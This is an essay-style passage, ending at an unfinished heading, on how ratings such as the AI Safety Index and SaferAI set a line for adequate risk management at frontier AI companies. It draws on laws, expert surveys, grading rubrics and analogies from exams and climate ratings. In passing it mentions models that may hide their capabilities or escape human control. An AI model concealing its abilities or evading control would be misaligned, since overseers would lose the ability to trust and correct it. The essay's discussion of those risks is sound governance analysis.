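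California's law covers models that companies use only internally as well as those they release. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition determines which risks a framework must cover, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

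New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that went further. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a safety requirement, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois adds an outside auditor, who can check whether a company did what it promised. But a company with a weak policy could pass the audit by following that policy. The institute's reviewers warned that the new laws will matter only if authorities enforce them rigorously and don't treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

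National differences make it even harder to use the law as a common standard. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks or specifies how companies should assess them. China does have detailed technical standards for generative AI. They are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether companies comply with binding rules. One of them, TC260-003, sets pass marks, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. The questions mostly concern prohibited content rather than catastrophic risks, but the standard shows that an authority can set a numerical threshold.

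A rater could reasonably fail any company that breaks the law. Obeying the law is much weaker evidence that a company's risk management is adequate, especially where the law lets each company choose its own standard.

### Expert agreement

Experts agree more than their public arguments suggest, at least about what kinds of things companies should do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. The survey listed 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. On average, respondents agreed with every statement.

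Some practices had almost unanimous support. In each case, 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it;
- test it for dangerous capabilities;
- have third parties audit it;
- restrict unsafe uses of it;
- have people attack it to find its weaknesses, which is known as red teaming.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) later found similar support for some of these measures. It surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and three stood out: risk assessments before release, third-party audits before release, and sharing information about incidents and security.

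Ziosi and colleagues, on the other hand, see a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about managing the risks of frontier AI. The findings are compatible because the surveys asked mainly about broad measures. Two experts can strongly agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, yet disagree about which tests to use and what result should stop a release. A threshold for adequate risk management has to specify those details.

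Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that experts haven't solved from cases where companies fail to carry out practices on which experts already agree. A rater can mark a company down for skipping an agreed practice without waiting for experts to resolve everything else. For example, a company that does no dangerous-capability testing has missed a requirement that nearly everyone in the 2023 survey supported. Raters can therefore use expert agreement to identify some companies as clearly inadequate, even though they can't yet use it to determine exactly where adequacy begins.

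The survey has limits as evidence. The researchers chose whom to invite, and 41 of the 92 experts did not reply. Experts can also share a mistake. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which Schuett co-wrote, treats expert opinion as weaker evidence than experiments or case studies, partly because experts may be biased.

The rubric suggests using a survey, ideally with more than 20 participants, or a Delphi study to grade frameworks. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. This process can reveal misunderstandings, but participants may adopt the most prominent person's view instead of the best-argued one. The rubric does not require consensus, and a report can show where the experts still disagree.

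### Effort commensurate with the stakes

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* defines its grades partly by whether a company's effort is "commensurate with the stakes". Graders also consider how well the framework satisfies each criterion and how much it could improve.

| Grade | How well the framework satisfies the criterion | What still needs improvement | Effort compared with the stakes |
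|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully | Only marginal points | Clearly commensurate |
| B | Mostly | Minor areas | Appears commensurate |
| C | In its core aspects | Notable areas | Just short of commensurate |
| D | Partially | Major areas | Not commensurate |
| E | Minimally | Significant weaknesses | Clearly not commensurate |
| F | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from commensurate |

On this reading, the line between adequate and inadequate risk management falls between B and C, because a company's effort appears to match the danger at a B but fall slightly short of it at a C.

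One of the rubric's seven criteria, credibility, measures how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. The rubric describes this as an objective measure, "not necessarily linked to existing best practices". According to the rubric, an ideal framework might forbid a company to train any frontier model until someone could formally verify that it was safe. A company could therefore adopt every practice that experts currently recommend and still get a poor grade for credibility. Unlike the "state-of-the-art" standard in the AI Safety Index, this criterion does not shift with current practice.

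The approach also requires more of companies as their models become more dangerous, without anyone having to agree on an exact probability. But graders do have to judge how much harm a model could do. Suppose two graders read the same framework. One thinks the company's next model could at worst help amateurs write malicious software, while the other thinks it could escape human control. The first might give the framework a B and the second a D, and both would be applying the scale correctly.

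Effort is also an imperfect guide to safety. A company could spend heavily on a problem that nobody knows how to solve, and the danger would remain. According to the rubric, many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, and graders may have trouble telling six levels apart.

A rater can combine these approaches. Surveys of experts and practice in other industries are most useful for deciding what a company should do. To decide how well the company must do it, a rater needs a risk tolerance, or at least a view of the stakes. Only the law can authorize anyone to enforce the resulting standard.

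### How examiners set a pass mark without consensus

Examiners have a similar problem. Senior doctors may disagree about how much a new doctor needs to know, but a licensing exam still needs a pass mark. The Angoff method, which the testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971, combines their views to set that mark.

The judges first describe a candidate who is just good enough to pass. For each question, each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the exam's pass mark is the average across the judges. Here is an invented exam with five questions, each worth one mark.

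| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Judge's pass mark | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.80 |

The average of the three pass marks is 3.30, or 66%, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. Judge B would also have passed a candidate with three. Examiners often let judges discuss and revise their estimates, but the judges don't have to agree. Examiners can also report how uncertain the pass mark is. Here its standard error, which depends on how much the judges differ and how many there are, is about 0.29 marks.

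#### Would it work for nine companies?

A rater could ask judges what score a barely adequate AI company would get on each part of a rating. The next table shows an example with invented judges and estimates for SaferAI's four dimensions, which all have the same weight.

| Dimension | Lenient judge | Moderate judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 45% | 70% | 85% |
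| Risk treatment | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Risk governance | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Judge's adequacy line | 50% | 71% | 88% |

The average line is about 70%. The strictest and most lenient judges are 38 points apart, but all three would find every company in SaferAI's study inadequate, since the highest score was 34%. Their disagreement would affect the verdict if a company reached the peer ceiling of 54%, which only the lenient judge would accept. A rater who published all three lines would show readers how far the judges disagreed and whether the disagreement changed the result.

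Having only a few companies does not in itself prevent judges from setting a passing score. Angoff's basic calculation uses no candidate's actual results, so it would give the same score for nine companies or nine hundred, whereas in the Hofstee method judges also state what share of candidates may fail.

A barely adequate AI company is harder to imagine than a barely competent doctor. Senior doctors can think of new doctors who were only just competent, but there is no agreed example of such a company. Examiners can also check later whether people who barely passed do their jobs well. Raters can't easily do the same when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because a company might avoid one for ten years through either care or luck.

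The judges would therefore need a written description of the barely adequate company before they began. Such a company might be one that keeps its yearly risk of catastrophe just below a stated tolerance. The judges could then use the Angoff method to turn that tolerance into a score, but the tolerance itself would have to be set some other way.

Averaging causes another problem, because a company's excellent governance could offset its weak protection against model theft. A rater who considers some safeguards indispensable should set a minimum score for each of them as well as for the total.

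### Does the line just express the rater's beliefs?

Critics can fairly say that a rater's definition of adequate risk management reflects its own view of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute had recruited figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The institute's index includes an indicator for whether a company has endorsed that statement, so the institute counts support for its own campaign as evidence of good conduct. A company that is openly trying to build superintelligence can hardly sign.

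This indicator has little effect on the grades. If a reviewer weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, raising a company's grade on this one from an F to an A+ would add about 0.07 to its overall score. Reviewers' beliefs about who bears the burden of proof probably matter more. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that he wanted an "FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. Reviewers who share that view are more likely to count missing evidence against a company, which may be why the panel disagreed about doing so.

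The institute acknowledges that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. These precautions are sensible, but they can't make the standard for adequate risk management neutral, because how much risk people should accept is partly a question of values. SaferAI faces a similar objection, since it wrote the framework, derived the criteria from it and scored the companies.

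#### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 index, made a more specific complaint. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a report by the news agency AFP, quotes the French company as saying that the ranking penalises open-weight models, which users can download and modify. Mistral argued that the institute had designed its assessment for closed models. Companies that use an open-weight model decide how to adjust and deploy it, and can build the safety controls their own situation requires.

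Tegmark replied that he had expected more from Mistral because Europe has led on AI safety. He also pointed out that the company had not answered the institute's survey. "We reached out many, many times," he said, according to NDTV. Mistral told AFP that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Tegmark's reply explains some of the missing evidence but doesn't address whether the indicators suit open models.

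Some of these criteria are a poor fit for open models. One is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (retraining it on new data). A company can restrict fine-tuning on its own servers, but has far less control once people have downloaded the model. SaferAI's criteria on preventing theft make equally little sense for a model that anyone may copy.

But much of what Mistral lacked has nothing to do with open weights. A company can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test a model for dangerous capabilities whether or not it releases the weights. Mistral promised to publish a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release many open-weight models, and all three ranked above Mistral. This suggests that openness alone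 did not put Mistral last, though the complaint may still be partly right, since all four companies were in the bottom five.

Releasing a model's weights also doesn't make a company open about its methods. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, in its *Mistral Transparency Report*, gave Mistral 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. Mistral states on its help pages that it does not share information about its training datasets.

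A fair standard for open models would probably be more lenient about controls that the developer can't operate after release and stricter about testing beforehand. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can restrict access to it, but can't recall copies of a model whose weights it has released.

Changing the indicators might not satisfy Mistral, because its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, disagrees with the institute about the danger itself as well as about how to measure a company's response to it. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reported that Mensch called the US debate over AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down.

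### Does the line have to rise with capability?

A company can need stronger safeguards even when the acceptable level of risk stays the same. Campos and colleagues link safeguards to that level of risk with two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, for example through its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. When the risk indicator passes a threshold, the control indicator must pass a corresponding threshold to keep the risk acceptable.

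Suppose society will accept a 1% chance per year that criminals use a certain company's model to shut down a power grid. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance each year that a capable group makes one attempt. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Chance that an attempt succeeds without safeguards | Yearly risk without safeguards | Chance of stopping an attempt that the safeguards must provide |
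|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 25% | 5% | 80% |
| Next | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Later | 100% | 20% | 95% |

The tolerance is 1% in every row. If the company kept its safeguards at 80% as its models improved, its yearly risk would rise from 1% to 2% and then to 4%, and it would no longer be adequate even though it had not weakened anything. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice companies may have to limit their models' capabilities instead.

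AI capabilities have been rising quickly. The Future of Life Institute points to Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Safeguards that were good enough for an earlier chatbot could be badly inadequate for a system like Mythos.

Stelling and colleagues score companies on a fixed list of practices so that readers can track each company's progress over time. That is a good reason to keep the list fixed, but a company could earn the same percentage two years running while its models became far more dangerous. To avoid this, a rater could keep the practice score and separately state the level of capability that the company's safeguards could adequately handle. Readers could then distinguish a company that had cut back on safety from one whose safeguards had not kept up with its models.

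The same reasoning could lower the requirements for a company with weaker models. This would be fair only if the company had tested its models and could show that they lacked the relevant dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, neither the company nor a rater knows which safeguards the company needs. The minimum standard for every frontier developer should therefore include testing for dangerous capabilities.

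Some companies have adopted policies that could instead lower requirements. Stelling and colleagues found that several measure their risk relative to competitors. One of the institute's reviewers criticised policies that let a company apply its rules less strictly if its rivals don't follow similar ones. If every company had such a policy, they could all weaken their safeguards as their models became more dangerous, while still claiming to have kept their commitments.

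## What does a rating tell anyone when every company fails?

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI has yet judged any company's overall risk management adequate. Their ratings can still show how far each company is from the standard and whether it is getting closer, but only if the scale separates one low score from another.

### The best grades so far

In July 2026 the institute considered all nine companies in the AI Safety Index inadequate, but only three got an F overall. A C+ is a passing grade for an American student, and some readers seem to interpret the index's grades the same way. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) summarised the July 2025 index as showing that companies did a "poor or only adequate job".

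The table covers all four editions, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Edition | Companies | Best overall grade | Best existential-safety grade | Companies with an F in existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C (2.13) | D+ | 3 |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | D | 5 |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | D | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 6 |

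Anthropic earned the best overall grade every time. Its score rose by half a point between the first two editions, but the institute also cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and changed the panel, so the company's progress may explain only part of the rise. In the three editions since, the top score has stayed within 0.03 points.

No company has ever scored above a D+ for existential safety. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) noted that the December 2025 report was the second in a row with no grade above a D. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, which only returned the top grade to its 2024 level.

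In its key findings for July 2026, the institute writes that "No company exceeds C-" in existential safety, but the highest grade in its results table is a D+. The statement is true, since a D+ is lower than a C-, but a reader would probably assume that at least one company got a C-. The table is the better guide because it lists each company's grade.

SaferAI also rated no company better than "weak" in July 2025. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, told Semafor that writing plans down at all had been a big step for many companies, but that many were "still far from what experts consider to be adequate".

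### Do the scores crowd at the bottom?

A floor effect is the loss of information when most scores fall at the bottom of a scale. If an arithmetic test is so hard that every pupil gets zero, the teacher can't tell a pupil who nearly understands fractions from one who can't add.

The overall scores don't show a severe floor effect. In July 2026 the institute's scores spanned more than half its scale, from 0.33 to 2.66. SaferAI's ran from 8% to 34%, so the best company scored about four times as high as the worst. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition of the index, despite changes in the indicators and the panel. That consistency would be unlikely if the order were mostly noise, though several reviewers served on more than one panel and may have carried over their opinions of the companies.

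Low scores can also show changes over time. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings, and Meta overtook it in July 2025. Between the two ratings, SaferAI stopped counting documents other than safety frameworks, which may account for some of the change.

#### Where the floor effect is real

The domain grades lose much more information. The institute published 54 of them in July 2026 (nine companies in six domains), and 18 were Fs. In December 2025, 8 of 48 were Fs. Mistral, new to the index, received 5 of the 18, but the total for the other eight companies still rose from 8 to 13.

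The clearest case is existential safety, where Meta and Mistral both got an F. Reviewers were glad that Meta had started to engage with the risks of frontier AI, whereas the institute described Mistral as the most dismissive of all the companies. Meta's grade may not change for some time even if the company keeps improving, and Mistral's can't fall any further.

An overall score can hide a failure that companies share. Alibaba Cloud scored more than twice as high as Mistral in July 2026, but both got an F for existential safety, so Alibaba Cloud's lead comes almost entirely from other domains. The bottom six companies all got an F in existential safety, which covers the loss of control over advanced AI, so a reader who cares mainly about that risk can learn little from their order.

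The 2024 edition also gave domain scores as numbers, which show differences between companies with the same F. For existential safety, xAI scored 0.35, Meta 0.17 and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) 0, and the scorecard gave all three an F.

Part of the problem is how letters convert to numbers. On the American grade-point scale, a D- is worth 0.7 and an F 0, with nothing in between, while neighbouring grades higher up are only 0.3 or 0.4 apart. A reviewer who thinks a company has done slightly more than nothing must give it either 0 or 0.7. If four reviewers graded existential safety in 2024, one D- and three Fs would average about 0.17, and two D-s and two Fs would average 0.35. The difference between Meta and xAI could therefore have come from a single reviewer's choice.

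On some individual criteria, SaferAI's percentages cluster at or near zero. Stelling and colleagues gave every company 0% or 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified before, and seven of the twelve got 0% for involving internal auditors. Criteria like these lower every company's score but do little to distinguish the companies.

#### Which gaps mean something?

In July 2026, Z.ai led Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, a gap that one reviewer could have erased. If four reviewers graded each domain, the minimum in 2024, and one of them had raised Alibaba Cloud's grade in one domain by a single step of 0.3, its overall score would have risen by 0.0125.

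The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is 0.69. To close it, every reviewer would have had to raise Meta by more than two steps in every domain. Ordinary differences of opinion are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

Between these extremes, outsiders can't calculate how uncertain a score is. They would need to know how much the reviewers disagreed, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers will be candid. Suppose four reviewers all give one company a D (1.0) in a domain, while four others give a rival two Fs (0) and two Cs (2.0). Both companies average 1.0, but the standard error is zero for the first and about 0.58 for the second. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming reviewers, and readers would then know whether xAI's lead of 0.18 over DeepSeek is large compared with the reviewers' disagreement.

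### The case for publishing uniformly low grades

Every company may deserve a low grade. One reviewer for the July 2025 index wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI under control. If that was true, a grader who gave the best company an A for existential safety would have misinformed the public.

Critics can reply that a whole class will also fail if the exam is badly designed, as when a physics teacher sets questions from the wrong syllabus. One way to check is to see whether the graders ever give high marks. The index's panel gave Anthropic an A- for information sharing in December 2025 and a B+ in July 2026. SaferAI's researchers gave Anthropic 75% for its executive risk officer, on a criterion where most companies got nothing. Both sets of graders evidently recognise good work, but this doesn't prove that they have set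 the standard at the right level.

Missing evidence is a harder problem. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. When SaferAI published its July 2025 ratings, Google DeepMind objected that they did not account for all of its safety efforts. A rater can answer that the public shouldn't have to trust work it can't see, but that supports a low grade on transparency without showing that the unseen work is bad.

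#### Moving attention from the leader to the industry

If only one of the nine companies had done badly, its management would be the obvious explanation, but when all nine do badly, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as commercial pressure, weak regulation or a lack of known solutions.

Some of the coverage in July 2026 followed this reasoning. Axios suggested that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) put self-policing in the headline and left out the ranking. Tegmark had drawn a similar conclusion from the July 2025 results, arguing that "the only solution is legally binding safety standards".

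People still single out companies when every company fails. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for earning some of the worst possible grades, in a domain where every company got a D or an F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's own press release, announced "structural weaknesses" across the industry and also said that "top performers widen the gap".

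Tegmark's conclusion also needs more support than the grades provide. They are evidence that voluntary measures have not been enough, but they don't show which laws would work. Every company may be failing because companies know how to manage the risks but are unwilling to pay for it, in which case a law can force them to. They may also be failing because nobody knows how to control a far more capable system. Requiring good control wouldn't work then, and legislators would have to consider restricting development instead. The EU also leads in AI safety regulation, by the institute's own account, yet Mistral came last. One company is weak evidence about a legal system, particularly a new one, but Mistral's result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that regulation by itself produces high grades.

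### The case against

#### Companies may dismiss a standard that nobody can meet

If the best company gets a C+ after years of effort, a manager at a weaker company might reasonably conclude that a high grade isn't worth pursuing. A standard far above current practice also makes it easy for executives to publicly dismiss the rater as unrealistic.

A rater can reduce this risk by recommending achievable steps. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort". It advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had already done. In December 2025 Anthropic was promising a public version, and by July 2026 it had published one. The institute also advised Z.ai to publish the safety framework it had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, but a year after this advice Z.ai still hadn't. These cases don't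 show how much the recommendations mattered, since Anthropic might have published its policy anyway, but they do show that a rater can accompany a low grade with tasks that a company is able to complete.

Completing a task may not raise a company's grade. Anthropic got an A- for governance in July 2025 and a B a year later, after it had published the policy. The institute had moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing in the meantime, so the two grades measure somewhat different things. Still, a manager who had pushed for the policy could not have pointed to a higher governance grade.

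#### Readers may stop distinguishing between companies

When every company fails, readers may remember only that and ignore the rest of the table. A customer who believes all suppliers are equally unsafe has no reason to prefer the safer ones, so the better companies lose a reward for their extra work.

When every company fails, a rating can still be useful if it also shows how far apart the companies are. In July 2026 the scores fell into three groups, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead, Meta some way behind them and the other five companies lower still. Those differences are useful even to a reader who considers all nine companies inadequate. The grades are less useful for existential safety, where six companies received an F and readers need the reviewers' comments to compare them.

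#### A young field and mature standards

The most common defence of the companies is that their field is new. Aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their safety practices, whereas most AI companies with a safety framework wrote it after the Seoul summit in 2024. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores "may be natural given the nascency" of AI risk management. On this view, a rater who holds a two-year-old practice to the standards of 2026 aviation is certain to give it a low score.

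This explains some low scores well, but it doesn't make the risk management adequate. A learner driver may be doing very well for a third lesson and still be unfit to drive alone. Even if the learner isn't to blame for that, other road users would be at risk.

Stelling and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can follow the same slow path. Accidents could be irreversible, models may hide what they can do, and capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. Companies may also be under unusually strong pressure to put speed before safety because they expect AI to be so valuable.

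If the youth of the field were the main cause of the low scores, companies should do worst where the science is missing and much better where they could copy an established practice. Measuring how dangerous a model is requires new science, but companies could copy risk officers, internal audits and board oversight of risk from other industries, which have had them for years. Yet the median score for risk governance was 20%, barely above the 17% for risk analysis and evaluation.

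A company may be too new to have needed a large internal audit department, and its actual governance may be better than its framework suggests. Even so, the field's youth is a much weaker excuse for low scores on governance than for low scores on risk analysis.

Youth should also become less of an excuse with time, and the record is mixed. All six companies in the 2024 index had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Three had done so by December 2024, and five by July 2026. But over roughly the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Inexperience can explain a missing commitment more easily than a withdrawn one, unless the company has learned that the original promise was misconceived.

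### A comparison with climate ratings

The Climate Action Tracker has published uniformly poor results for much longer. Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, run it and rate the climate policies and targets of about 40 countries and the EU. The standard is the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Since September 2021 the tracker has used five overall categories:

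| Category | Warming if every country acted in the same way |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Within the 1.5°C limit |
| Almost sufficient | Above 1.5°C but below 2°C |
| Insufficient | Between 2°C and 3°C |
| Highly insufficient | Between 3°C and 4°C |
| Critically insufficient | More than 4°C |

When the tracker introduced these categories, only The Gambia was in the top one, and by 2024 no country was. The researchers still did not move the 1.5°C line to match the best countries.

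The lower categories remain useful because each corresponds to a different outcome. Two countries can both be inadequate while one is on course for 2.5°C of warming and the other for more than 4°C, and readers can understand why the difference matters. The tracker also publishes a single projection for the whole world, so readers can see the collective failure as well as the differences between countries. Under the policies in place in 2024, the projection was about 2.7°C by 2100.

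Raters of AI companies can't copy this directly. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but nobody can convert a D in existential safety into a probability of catastrophe. The boundary between a D and an F is based on expert judgement about practices rather than on measured consequences.

It is also hard to tell whether the tracker's ratings have changed national policy, because elections, energy prices and pressure from other countries also influence the targets that governments submit every five years under the Paris Agreement. The tracker shows that a rater can keep an almost unattainable top category for years and still publish informative results, but it is much weaker evidence that such ratings make anyone improve.

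### Making low scores more informative

A rater can add detail at the bottom of a scale without making it any easier to reach the top. SaferAI already does this by separating scores of 0%, 10% and 25%. The Future of Life Institute could return to publishing domain scores as numbers, as it did in 2024, and could let reviewers give partial credit below a D-. An invented scale for existential safety might look like this:

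| Points | What the company has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignored or dismissed the risk of losing control of advanced AI |
| 0.2 | Publicly acknowledged the risk |
| 0.4 | Published relevant research or begun monitoring its own models for signs of the problem |
| 0.6 | Published a partial plan with major gaps |
| 0.7 (D-) | Met the existing description of a D- |

Meta would probably score higher than Mistral on this scale, but neither would be closer to an undeserved pass. The extra steps would add information only if reviewers could apply them consistently, so each one should describe something an outsider can check.

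A rater could also set dated milestones, such as expecting every company to publish a safety framework by the end of 2026, set measurable danger thresholds by the end of 2027 and pass an independent audit by the end of 2028. A company that met the first two deadlines would still be inadequate, but its managers and the public could see that it was on schedule. Milestones would also expose backsliding. In July 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with running the only human trials on biological risk, but a year later no company had run uplift trials for the flagship model that the panel graded.

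Companies may present a milestone as if it were the standard. Next to every milestone, a rater should state how far it falls short of adequacy. The rater should also publish the dates in advance so that it can't quietly postpone them. Some milestones should depend on capability as well as dates. If a company's audit isn't due yet but it builds a model that can help make biological weapons, it needs the audit before it releases the model.

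#### Handicaps and moving standards

In 2024 the institute considered a different remedy, a small bonus for xAI and Zhipu AI because they had fewer staff or weaker models. It dropped the idea for simplicity and stated that this did not affect the ranking. The size of the bonus is unclear. The report's main text describes it as a third of a point, which would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32. Such a bonus can make a comparison of effort fairer, but the score then no longer measures whether a company's safety is adequate, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

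Changing the standard between editions makes scores hard to compare over time. For its 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* set a stricter standard for useful disclosure and added indicators on new subjects. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, but warned that the criteria had changed. The index had also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Some companies may have become more secretive, but readers can't tell by how much from the fall in the average.

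Sometimes a rater has to update its criteria because new dangers appear and old tests become too easy. It can keep its scores comparable over time by scoring the same evidence under both the old and the new criteria for one edition. If a company gets 40 under the new criteria and would have got 55 under the old ones, readers know that 15 points of the apparent decline came from the change in criteria.

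## Does ranking companies against each other make them improve?

A company that is years away from adequate risk management can still try to overtake the rival ranked just above it. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, companies may improve their frameworks because they got a poor grade or want to be seen as "best in class". The paper argues that this could lead to a "race to the top" if enough companies did it, especially when the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate.

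Wanting to escape an F is a separate motive from wanting to be best in class, because only the second requires rivals. Stelling and colleagues add that comparison makes it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical once a rival has made it. They expect reputation to matter most when it affects hiring or relations with regulators.

### Two economic models of competition by rank

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out tournament theory in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). They wanted to know why an employer might pay workers by rank instead of by output. In their basic model, two equally able workers compete, and the one who produces more gets the larger prize. Output depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Each worker adds effort until the cost of a little more equals what it is worth:

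marginal cost of effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × increase in the chance of winning per unit of effort

If the prizes differ by $10,000 and an extra hour of work raises the chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points, that hour is worth $20 to the worker. People work harder when the gap between the prizes is larger, and less hard when luck matters more, because effort then has less influence on who wins.

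The employer only has to know who did better. Anything that helps or hinders both workers equally, such as a recession, doesn't change the ranking. But the model assumes that someone pays the prizes, that the workers are evenly matched or the employer gives the weaker one a handicap, and that the employer wants them to produce more.

A safety ranking awards no prize money. The top-ranked company may find it easier to recruit staff or reassure customers, but those benefits are uncertain. AI companies also compete to build the most capable model, and safety work that delays a release could hurt a company in that competition more than it helps in the safety ranking.

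In yardstick competition, which Andrei Shleifer described in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), a regulator compares companies with each other to set their prices. Suppose four water companies each have a local monopoly, and the regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. It sets each company's price at the average cost of the other three. If every company spends $10 per unit and one cuts its cost to $8, its price stays at $10 and it keeps the extra $2 per unit. The others have the same incentive, and once all four have cut their costs to $8, everyone's price falls to $8.

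Shleifer's model assumes that the companies are comparable, or that the regulator can correct for their differences. The regulator must also be willing to let an inefficient company lose money, and the companies must not collude. A private rater of AI companies can publish the comparison but can't set prices or impose losses, so any consequences have to come from customers, investors and governments.

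### Where the incentive disappears

A ranking gives a company the strongest incentive to improve when the contest is close. In the table's invented example, two companies compete for first place. Luck, such as which experts are on the panel, changes the gap between their scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. One company does enough work to raise its score by 0.1 points.

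| Company's position before the work | Chance of first place before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 63% | 13 |
| 0.3 behind | 16% | 25% | 9 |
| 0.3 ahead | 84% | 91% | 7 |
| 0.9 behind | 0.13% | 0.38% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 ahead | 99.87% | 99.96% | 0.09 |

The same work is worth over a hundred times as much to a company level with its rival as to one far ahead. A company far behind has almost as little reason to try. Anthropic has led every edition of the AI Safety Index, and in July 2026 it was 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, so the risk of losing first place may not motivate it much. Companies lower down can compete for the next place up instead, but Meta was 0.69 points behind the next company, Google DeepMind.

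A ranking also gives companies no reason to stop a shared decline. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the eight companies that appear in both editions of the index fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three stayed in the same order, and Z.ai stayed in fifth place despite losing about 20% of its score.

Relative pay appeals to employers because it cancels out anything that affects all workers equally, so a worker doesn't lose a bonus because of a recession. But ranking AI companies against each other also cancels out what they have in common, so if they all drop the same safeguard, the ranking doesn't change. The companies don't have to collude, since each only has to notice that its rivals are not doing any better.

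Finally, a company in last place can escape it without doing any work if the rater adds a weaker rival to the list.

### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development, and that some now made their promises conditional on what competitors do. The companies' wording differs more than this summary suggests.

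#### Anthropic

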